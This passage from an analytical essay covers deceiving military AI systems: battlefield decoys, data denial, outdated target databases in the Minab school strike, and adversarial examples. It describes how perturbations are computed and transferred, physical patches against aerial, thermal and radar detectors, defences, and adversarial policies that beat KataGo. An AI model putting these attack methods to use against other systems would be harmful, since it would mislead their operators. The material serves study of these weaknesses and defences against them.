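The PLA has staged such a deception at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night strike in which the Blue force seemed to destroy the Red force's artillery in waves. As Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the action and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander later explained that he had spread decoy guns and false signatures of units and troops over the range.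 Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had taken the fakes for real targets, and Blue had given away its own positions by firing at them.

The decoys therefore absorbed shells and also made Blue reveal itself, a benefit that the arithmetic above leaves out. But the account comes from the winning commander, and in an exercise the controllers decide what counts as destroyed. Defense One does not report how many decoys or false alerts there were, and there was no comparison with gunners working without AI. The account is fair evidence that deception can beat a force that uses AI, but much weaker evidence that the AI made the force easier to deceive.

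PLA writers want to imitate real equipment on several sensors at once. According to Defense One, the newspaper PLA Daily has described coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual profile, as well as its engine vibration. In the formula, this raises *f*₁ and *f*₂ together. Chinese companies already advertise some of the parts, such as full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving pieces. The PLA also trains its own personnel to recognize decoys. In August 2023, one of its air force drone regiments added "real and fake targets" to its drills and made pilots tell them apart.

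Russia has used decoys in far larger numbers. Since 2024 it has mixed two unarmed types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, into its drone attacks on Ukraine. Maurin (2026) explains in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so a small, cheap aircraft returns about the same echo as an armed Shahed. He cites media reports that decoys made up 50% of the swarms, and links to a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform that puts the share at about 40%. The share may well have varied from month to month.

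Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If half the drones in a swarm of 100 are decoys and the defender, unable to tell which, fires one $500,000 interceptor at each drone, it spends $25 million on decoys that cost Russia at most $500,000. The stock of interceptors matters even more than the money, because an interceptor fired at a foam decoy can't be used against the next missile. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors such as the Sting drone, which costs $2,500. Fifty of them would cost $125,000, less than the 50 decoys if each decoy costs anywhere near $10,000. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy to wear down Russian air defences.

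Miller (2026) reports in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russia has put mannequins in trenches to deceive Ukrainian drones. An image classifier could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, as could a human pilot watching a small, blurred video, and either mistake could waste ammunition. A decoy like this can fool people as well as models, whereas an adversarial example is an input computed to fool a particular model and may look like nothing at all to a person.

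### Who or what the decoys fool

Reports of a successful decoy often leave unclear whether it fooled a person, used up a weapon or misled a model. There is good evidence for the first two. Maurin, who worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, describes a fake radio call he made in January 2025. His side didn't know who held a certain trench, so he pretended to be in it and called for help on a channel the Russians were intercepting. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The call had fooled people and revealed that the Russians were there. The prices and numbers of drones are enough to show that decoys use up interceptors, since a defender who fires at a decoy loses the interceptor whether a person or a model made the mistake.

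There is little evidence about how decoys affect automated classifiers. Russian drone decoys work through their radar returns, and there is no published account of how often Ukrainian software mislabelled a Gerbera or whether software made the decision to fire. Maurin, whose company develops decoys and who would gain from a stronger claim, describes the effect on classifiers as a proposal, not something he has observed. He expects that a new decoy may work at first, but that the effect will fade as developers add confirmed examples to the training set and the model learns to label the decoy as a fake. Ukraine has been able to gather examples of the Gerbera since 2024.

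This suggests that a decoy's value against AI depends on how fast the other side retrains its models compared with how fast the decoy maker can change the design. It also suggests saving the best decoys for an important moment. There is less need to save decoys used against interceptors, because a defender may shoot at even a suspected decoy rather than risk letting an armed drone through.

### Too many signals to check

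The PLA Daily series divides attacks on an enemy's AI into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on computing power include strikes on data centres and what PLA writers call soft kill, which floods the enemy's computers with electromagnetic noise and false signals to tie up their capacity and slow the enemy's decisions.

The idea that false signals can overload a military AI system is less convincing for image classifiers than for the rest of the chain. A typical neural network uses about the same amount of computation on a picture of noise as on a picture of a launcher, and the number of pictures depends on the sensor, not the enemy. False signals can do more harm to software that matches reports with one another, because it may have to compare each new report with many others. They can also fill a radio link that has little spare capacity.

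Analysts' time is probably the tightest limit. Suppose they can examine 22 alerts before the launchers move. The classifier flags the same 18 real launchers in both cases, but the analysts would find on average 11 of them among the 36 alerts in the crude-decoy case and 6 among the 66 alerts in the good-decoy case. More analysts, or software that does the first check, would raise the limit. Long runs of false alarms may also reduce the staff's confidence in the system.

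### The "data desert"

The Forge's essay on Australian strategy proposes withholding data on a large scale to create a "data desert", an area where an opponent's AI gets nothing it can use and Australian forces can operate unseen. The methods are jamming, which drowns a receiver in noise; spoofing, which supplies a plausible false signal, such as a wrong satellite-navigation position; and operational silence, in which units switch off their radios and radars. The essay also recommends that the government and the armed forces remove doctrine and other traces of themselves from the internet. It presents these measures as cheap and ready to use now, while Australia builds more advanced counter-AI.

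The proposal contains a sound idea. A classifier can't find a launcher that leaves no trace in the image, and fusion software can't match an intercept that never happened. Publishing less would also leave less material for the open-source forecasting software that the PLA wants. But the essay doesn't examine how the proposal would work against an opponent with satellites.

Jamming a drone's radio link doesn't affect a satellite's camera, and radio silence doesn't hide a ship's hull. Radar satellites can be jammed, but the interference tends to leave bright streaks in the image, from which an analyst can infer that there is a powerful transmitter in the area. More generally, a gap in normally plentiful data is itself a clue, and an opponent who loses coverage of one stretch of coast can send other sensors to look at it.

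Several sensors are also much harder to starve than one. If each of *n* independent sensors has a probability *q* of detecting a unit, the probability that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If three independent sensors each have a 50% chance of detecting a unit, the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%. To lower that combined chance to 50% for a single look, the defender has to reduce each sensor's chance to about 21%. Satellites pass repeatedly, and over six looks with a combined chance of 50% each, the chance of detection rises above 98% unless the unit moves or improves its hiding. In practice, looks are not fully independent, since a shed that hides a launcher on Monday probably hides it on Tuesday too. Physical cover therefore protects better against repeated passes than noise does.

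Silence also puts the side that uses it at a serious disadvantage. An air defence unit with its radar off can't warn anyone of aircraft. A headquarters that receives no reports from its units loses track of the battle, and any decision support system it runs is short of data, as the enemy's is. Jamming can interfere with friendly radios and navigation, and enemy receivers can locate the jammer. Taking documents off the internet is less disruptive, but it doesn't remove the copies that foreign agencies and public web archives already hold.

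The Forge acknowledges two other risks: allies may distrust a partner that creates information voids, and an adversary may treat the voids as a reason to escalate. It concludes that the rewards outweigh the risks, which seems doubtful for a whole region over a long period. A smaller version is more believable, in which a unit stops transmitting for the few hours of a move while false signals continue from its old position, so that the adversary sees no gap in its data. Maurin describes something close to this at Pokrovsk, where his side pretended by radio to hold some ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere. The essay also goes too far in claiming that a machine trained on abundant data is "helpless" in a data desert, because the people who run it can wait, look again or work without it.

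### Outdated records and the strike on Minab

Some of the data that reach a decision support system come from databases of known sites rather than from sensors. An entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it may be wrong years later. The gravest known case from the 2026 war with Iran is the US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. Amnesty International puts the toll at 156, including more than 120 children, and there is still no final count.

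The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been part of the compound. An Amnesty analysis of satellite imagery, cited by Air Force Times, found that the wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website. None of this was secret, and nothing suggests that Iran had tried to disguise the building as a military one.

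In March, WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported a preliminary finding from the military's own inquiry that US Central Command had relied on target coordinates from outdated data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, later reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the systems involved did not exchange information. CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Σγούρδου (2026) of HuffPost Greece. These are different failures with different remedies, but both may have happened, since the note concerned this one building and the warnings seem to have concerned the database in general.

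A UN fact-finding mission separately found in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a missile that strayed from the base next door, and it fits a wrong entry in a target list. The US government rejects the mission's report but has not published its own. The Pentagon had nearly finished its investigation months before the UN finding, and advisers to the defence secretary told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report does not appear to have been released since.

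It is still not publicly known whether AI played any part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped choose weapons and top-priority targets in the campaign. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target.

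Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not create targets directly and works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. They said the mistake was probably an ordinary human error, not the result of new technology. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Most of these people were unnamed and spoke in March, before the fuller accounts of the inquiry, and the military had an interest in protecting a system it was using every day.

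Their explanation is still the best supported, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI later in the process. The school may have been on a list that people drew up years before, in which case the software may have had nothing to do with it. Or Maven may have taken the old entry from a database and ranked it with the other entries. Officials could truthfully call that a human error, since a person wrote the entry and others failed to correct it, but the software would still have carried the mistake into the strike plan. No evidence has emerged that a classifier labelled an image of the school as military.

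Software might also have caught the error by comparing old and new satellite images, a task that suits machine learning. The walls, entrances and play area were all visible from above, and analysts can make the same comparison by eye. Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review, and that without one, people working from the old information had little reason to doubt the target. Armed forces buy systems like Maven partly to connect separate databases, but those connections have to carry corrections as well as targets, and the analyst's correction at Minab evidently was not passed on.

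If 1% of the sites on a target list change their use each year and nobody updates the entries, nearly 100 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years. The true rate is unknown and may be far lower. At half an hour per site, rechecking the first day's 1,000 or so targets would take about 500 hours of analysts' time. A staff can find that time in the months before a war but would struggle to on the first day.

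## Model errors that can be found and reused

A decoy or an old database entry gives a model false information about the world. A model can also make a mistake on an input that a person would find easy. Because its internal numbers stay fixed between updates, it will repeat the mistake every time it receives that input.

Human errors vary more than the errors of identical copies of a model. Suppose ten analysts each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking a half-hidden launcher. The chance that all ten overlook it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If ten headquarters run copies of one classifier that misses the launcher, all ten miss it. An opponent who finds such an error can use it against every copy until someone notices and the developers retrain the model.

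### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an input altered specifically to fool a model, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that

maximises ℓ(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, and ℓ is again the loss. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any one pixel, and *ε* is the limit on that size, usually too small for a person to see a difference. Training adjusts *θ* to make the loss small, whereas the attacker keeps *θ* fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Both use the gradient, which shows whether raising each number in *θ* or pixel in the image would raise or lower the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss.

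Such inputs exist partly because images have so many pixels. A very simple classifier might multiply each of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 grey image by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, add up the results, and report a launcher if the total is above zero. If an image of a launcher gives a total of 0.5, an attacker can make the classifier miss it by changing every pixel by 1% of the brightness range in whichever direction lowers the total. This reduces the total by 65,536 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.66, which takes it below zero. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.003. A classifier can therefore cope with ordinary noise and still fail on a computed change. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this when the change is small.

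The other part of the explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people don't notice. An attacker who alters those textures removes evidence the model was using, although the object looks the same to a person. A model that relies on grass to recognise a cow is a cruder example of the same problem. Researchers still disagree about how much each part explains.

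### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs a model to compute a gradient. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as ships and trucks, and it classified 73% of them correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Where the attacker did not have the network, they trained a substitute and used it to compute the changes to the photographs.

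| What the attacker knows | Network's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| The full model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An input that fools one model tends to fool others trained on similar data. This is called transfer, and it allowed the attack to work without access to the target model. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the attacker who knew least cut the network's accuracy to only a little above chance.

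This probably overstates how well attacks transfer in war. Zhang and colleagues point out that the photographs in the collection are very similar, so the substitute model may have closely resembled the target model. The attacker could also digitally change every pixel of an image. When the team blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an opponent with a different camera, the attack became slightly weaker.

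An attacker who can submit many inputs to a model and see its outputs can copy it by training a substitute to reproduce them. The Forge's December 2025 overview of attacks on military AI lists this as extraction. Simple models are easy to copy. The classifier in the example above has 65,536 unknown weights, so if the attacker can see its exact totals, 65,536 well-chosen images are enough to solve for all of them. Copying a neural network exactly takes far more queries, but the attacker only needs a substitute that makes similar mistakes.

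An attacker can also adjust an input by trial and error, without making a copy of the model. FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on software that recognises speakers by voice, uses only the target's outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, and 34% to 68% when transferred to other models. Most of those tests took place in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

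Few opponents can submit images to a classified targeting system. Opponents can watch what its owner strikes, but this is slow and rarely reveals whether the model or a person chose the target. Captured equipment may be a better source. If a captured drone carries its own model and the maker has not protected it well, an opponent could gain full knowledge of the software in every drone of that type.

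### One flaw in many systems

If a military system was built from a model that anyone can download, an opponent can look for its flaws without capturing anything. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that attackers can take as long as they like to study public models for weaknesses. Developers who adapt such a model to military images usually retrain only a small part of it, so flaws in the rest are likely to survive. Feldman and colleagues also observed that one model is often the best for a given task, so many systems share it and it becomes a single point of failure.

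They argued this without testing it, but the conditions they described have become more common as military developers reuse ready-made models and Maven replaces older systems that might have failed in different ways.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to share errors, especially when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer, or have the same underlying design. If that trend continues, models will share more of their errors as they become more accurate.

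Different models' errors can overlap strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. With three wrong options, random errors would coincide a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

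*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters make errors of equal size with correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/3 of the error variance. That fraction is 47% at a correlation of 0.2 and 85% at 0.77, so the second and third models add little.

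The figures come from language models making ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. They apply most directly to software that summarises intelligence or drafts plans, and image classifiers may share fewer errors. A headquarters that checks one language model's assessment against another's may take their agreement as confirmation when both have made the same error.

### From pixels to painted surfaces

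An opponent usually can't reach the pixels in a military system, and so has to change the object and let the camera record it. Researchers showed in 2018 that this could work with a 3D-printed turtle whose patterned shell made a classifier see a rifle. But the attacker doesn't choose where the camera will be. The usual solution is to simulate many views and

choose *δ* to maximise the average of ℓ(*θ*; *t*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over the views *t*,

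where each *t* applies a different angle, distance or brightness to the patterned object. The attacker also has to use colours that a printer can reproduce. A pattern that has to work from every view generally works less well from any one of them.

In the best-known test from the air, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a car detector they had full knowledge of. They printed patterns on sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and put them on the roofs of three cars. Seen from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, the patterns cut the detector's average score for a car by 66% to 80%. From a drone at 60 metres, the cut ranged from 25% to 79%, depending on the car and the light. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked best in digital tests but did worse than the roof sheets in physical tests, perhaps because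 small errors in placement mattered more.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reprints those 2021 physical results, and its new tests are all digital. In the new tests, computed patterns reduced the detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and locating cars, from 56% to between 6% and 11%. Random patterns of the same size reduced it to between 20% and 40%, so much of the effect came from covering the car or its surroundings.

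Zhang and colleagues had less success outdoors. They drove a Jeep with printed patterns on it through desert and scrub while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They knew everything about the three detectors they were attacking, and in digital tests their patterns had cut detection to almost nothing. On the real Jeep, the patterns disrupted the detectors when the drone flew low but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve their details.

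The roof sheets worked from twice that height, so there is no universal limit. The pattern has to fill enough pixels, and how many it fills depends on its size, the lens and the distance. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, one of the roof sheets would fill about 4 by 3 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern meant for distant sensors might have to be as large as a football field.

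The camera's angle also matters. *CDUPatch* (2025), which describes a patch for both visible and infrared cameras, advises keeping the camera's angle to the patch within about 50 degrees. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable hull pattern for uncrewed boats on 33 to 37 images per detector. The pattern hid the boat in 18% to 23% of images when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and in at most 16.7% when the attacker had none. Weather can help or hinder such attacks. In this test, glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, presumably because they also hid the boat. The pattern never made a detector label the boat as a fishing or pleasure craft, and a radar would still have tracked it.

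### Heat, radar and radio

Infrared cameras record heat, so an attacker has to use materials that are colder or warmer than their surroundings. Most recent tests have been at close range, on people instead of vehicles. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), cold patches hid pedestrians from a detector 92.6% of the time at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres, though the effect weakened towards the far end. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) covered more angles, and its patterned clothing worked about 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 7% to 8% for ordinary clothes. Its success rate dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. A handheld shape in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) worked at 20 to 40 metres, with the camera within 15 degrees of head-on.

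Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tried to fool visible and thermal cameras together. They printed a coloured pattern on shirts and trousers and covered selected squares with thin aluminium film, which looks cold to a thermal camera. Volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, at different times of day, while the team filmed them from every side at 2 to 15 metres. Across 5,220 pairs of images, the clothes hid the wearer 61% to 79% of the time, depending on the detector, compared with 9% to 20% for ordinary clothes. In simulation, the figure was 99.6%.

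Radar requires different methods, because paint barely affects it. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal corner reflectors, which bounce radar waves back to their source and appear as bright spots. They computed where to place four reflectors on and around a military vehicle so that a classifier would misidentify it from any direction. This worked 69.1% of the time. When the attacker knew the radar's direction, a single reflector worked 99.2% of the time. Reflectors placed randomly, but still covering all directions, worked only 7.4% of the time, so the attack exploits specific weaknesses in the model rather than just adding clutter.

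The placements also worked against other classifiers, though with uneven success. But the crew would have to position the reflectors precisely and set them up again each time the vehicle moved. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar.

Radio signals are more promising for an attacker than images in one respect, because distance doesn't blur them the way it blurs a picture. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) attacked software that recognises a drone by its transmissions. A computed disturbance remained effective when transmitted through the air at various ranges. In the digital tests, ordinary noise had made almost no difference. The experiment kept the target drone on one channel, but many drones switch frequency constantly.

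### Whether RAND's doubts still hold

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They considered an opponent trying to conceal something valuable from aircraft and satellites. Such an opponent needs a good substitute model and a pattern that works at unknown distances, and often has simpler options. In an example from audio, a sophisticated computed attack cut the accuracy of speaker-identification software from 82% to 70%. Simply lowering the recording's sampling rate, a change that listeners did not notice, cut it to 32%.

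They also argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. In their own radar simulation, putting a reflector on each vehicle cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on examples with reflectors raised it back to 56%. Retraining might also counter the newer, optimised reflector placements.

One of their arguments is much weaker because it assumes that a detector's errors in different video frames are independent. They calculate that even if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a fixed model tends to repeat its mistakes on such similar images, so a pattern that works from one viewpoint could hide the vehicle for as long as the viewpoint hardly changes.

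The clothing experiment also shows that a single garment can fool two types of camera. This weakens the argument of Zhang and colleagues, who expected that combining several types of sensor would probably defeat an attack because each pattern was made for only one type. Using a separate detector for each camera still offers some protection. In digital tests, a pattern computed against any one of three detectors that merge the two cameras' pictures fooled a pair of separate detectors at most 1% of the time. But a pattern computed against all of these designs at once fooled detectors that had not been used to make it 76% to 99% of the time. Radar and radio intercepts are a better check than a second camera, because neither depends on what the surface looks like.

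The 2022 conclusion still seems right for vehicles seen from high altitude. None of the recent physical tests was run at anything near the distance of a satellite or a high-flying drone. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) ran its "real-world" tests on 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) limits its patterns to a fixed palette, which brings them closer to real camouflage and would make them less conspicuous, but doesn't solve the problem of distance.

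Patterned clothing could still plausibly defeat a guard camera or a ground robot a few metres away. It would do less against an attack drone that locks on to its target from farther off, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 15 metres in under a second. The RAND study did not cover false alarms, so it doesn't show whether computed patterns could make better decoys.

An attacker who can get into the network may not need a pattern that fools the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that, with such access, ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial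 attacks.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training makes a model practise on attacks. The developer chooses *θ* to

minimise the average over the training examples of max ℓ(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*), where the maximum is over all ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

In each round of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, labels the altered images correctly, and trains on them. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. The model also tends to become somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Most importantly, it learns to resist the kinds of change it was trained on but may still fail on others. Zhu and colleagues tested their clothing against eight defences, including adversarial training and three methods designed for object detectors, and it still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

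Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel, classifies each copy, and reports the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the votes. If the most common label has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has probability *p*₂, no change smaller than the certified radius

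*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

This radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1, which is outside the guarantee. A painted patch of 4 by 3 pixels that shifts each pixel's three colour values by 0.5 is a change of √(36 × 0.25) = 3, nearly five times the radius. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that a real threat can exceed the size limits that academics usually assume.

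The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the classifier already mistakes a launcher for a truck, smoothing certifies the wrong answer. The system estimates the two probabilities by running the model many times, often thousands, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the process is slow for large satellite images. More noise gives a larger radius but makes small objects harder to recognise.

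Changing how a force runs its models may help more against painted patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing each image at several scales, since a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. They also tested keeping spare models in case an opponent stole the one in use, but this lowered accuracy under attack when the models had to split the available training data. Against an opponent who knew nothing about the models, three models trained on a third of the data each were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it.

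Fast retraining is still the best response to a reusable error, but the defender has to discover the error first. Staff can discover a false alarm by checking the target, but a launcher that the classifier misses produces no alert, so they may learn of the error only when the launcher fires.

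## Anticipating what an AI system will recommend

Even if a decision support system always gives sensible advice, an opponent who can predict that advice can exploit the system by preparing for what it will recommend.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design, based on publicly available doctrine, for software that would analyse a mission, develop several plans, compare them in simulated battles and choose one. An opponent who had read the same doctrine could guess some of what such a system would recommend. Because the plans depend heavily on which enemy actions the software rates as most likely, the opponent could also try to change the recommendation by making one attack look more likely than another.

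### The guarding game

Suppose a defender has one mobile force and can station it in the north or the south. An attacker then picks one of the two places to attack. The table gives the probability that the defender holds.

| | Attack north | Attack south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard north | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Guard south | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the attacker knows where the force is, it attacks the other place. The defender then holds with probability 0.3 if it guards the north and 0.1 if it guards the south, so its chance of holding is at most 0.3 when the attacker knows its choice.

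Now suppose the defender guards the north with probability *p*, and the attacker knows *p* but not where the force is on the day. The probability of holding is

0.1 + 0.8*p* against an attack in the north, and 0.7 − 0.4*p* against an attack in the south.

At *p* = 0.5, both equal 0.5. Any other value of *p* lowers one of them, and the attacker will choose that one. Guarding each side half the time therefore gives the defender its best guaranteed result, 0.5.

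The exploitability of a strategy is this best guaranteed result minus the strategy's result against an opponent who knows it and replies as well as possible. It is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for a defender who always guards the north and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for one who always guards the south. A defender who guards the north three-quarters of the time holds with probability 0.7 against an attack in the north but only 0.4 against one in the south, so the exploitability of this strategy is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

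Random choice helps only if the outcome stays secret. If the attacker learns it every time, a defender who guards each side half the time holds with an average probability of 20%, which is worse than always guarding the north. A partly accurate forecast does less damage but still helps the attacker. If the forecast is right with probability *a*, whichever side the defender guards, the defender holds with probability 0.8 − 0.6*a*. This is 50% if the forecast is no better than a coin toss, 44% if it is right 60% of the time, and 38% if it is right 70% of the time.

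### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, let alone for a war. But researchers can find a minimum value for a program's exploitability by training another program to beat it and measuring how well that program does.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that anticipated the moves of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's internal numbers.

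The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

The team then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo played at a setting much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

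The adversary had learned one weakness in KataGo rather than become a strong player, since human amateurs could beat it. Perfect play guarantees half the games if the players take each colour equally often, so the adversary's win rate implies that KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.47. The adversary needed only a rough forecast of KataGo's moves, since it treated KataGo as if it played without search.

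The adversary needed a copy of KataGo to train against, and without further training it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People were much better at transferring the trick to other programs. One member of the team, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Others have since used it against several more programs. An armed force that once had access to a rival's system, or to a similar public one, might likewise find a trick that its officers could keep using after losing that access.

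KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But the team then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had taken, and it won 92% of games. A different adversary won 91% of games with a new trick that did not involve rings.

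The second defence was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new adversary still beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. That adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as many positions, but another adversary, trained for longer, won 42% even against a very deep search. The third defence, a program built on a different type of neural network, lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

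Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest defences that keep updating while the attacker learns. They also point to training methods designed to find strategies that are hard to exploit. Such methods have produced programs that beat professionals at poker, and they have also worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but the team did not test them in Go.

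These results are a few years old, and there seems to be no published test of whether newer versions of KataGo resist newly trained adversaries. Finding weaknesses has since become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a fast method that searches for situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an adversary.

An attacker in war has far less information and far fewer chances to practice than the adversary had in the Go experiments. Go has fixed rules and a board both players can see in full, and the adversary could play as many games as it liked against an opponent that never changed. Still, the experiments show that a system can be much better than people on average and also be easy to exploit.

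### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also starting to use language models to draft plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several US projects, including Thunderforge, a prototype meant to draft operation plans and test them in automated wargames, and Defense Llama, a military version of the open-weight model Llama 3.

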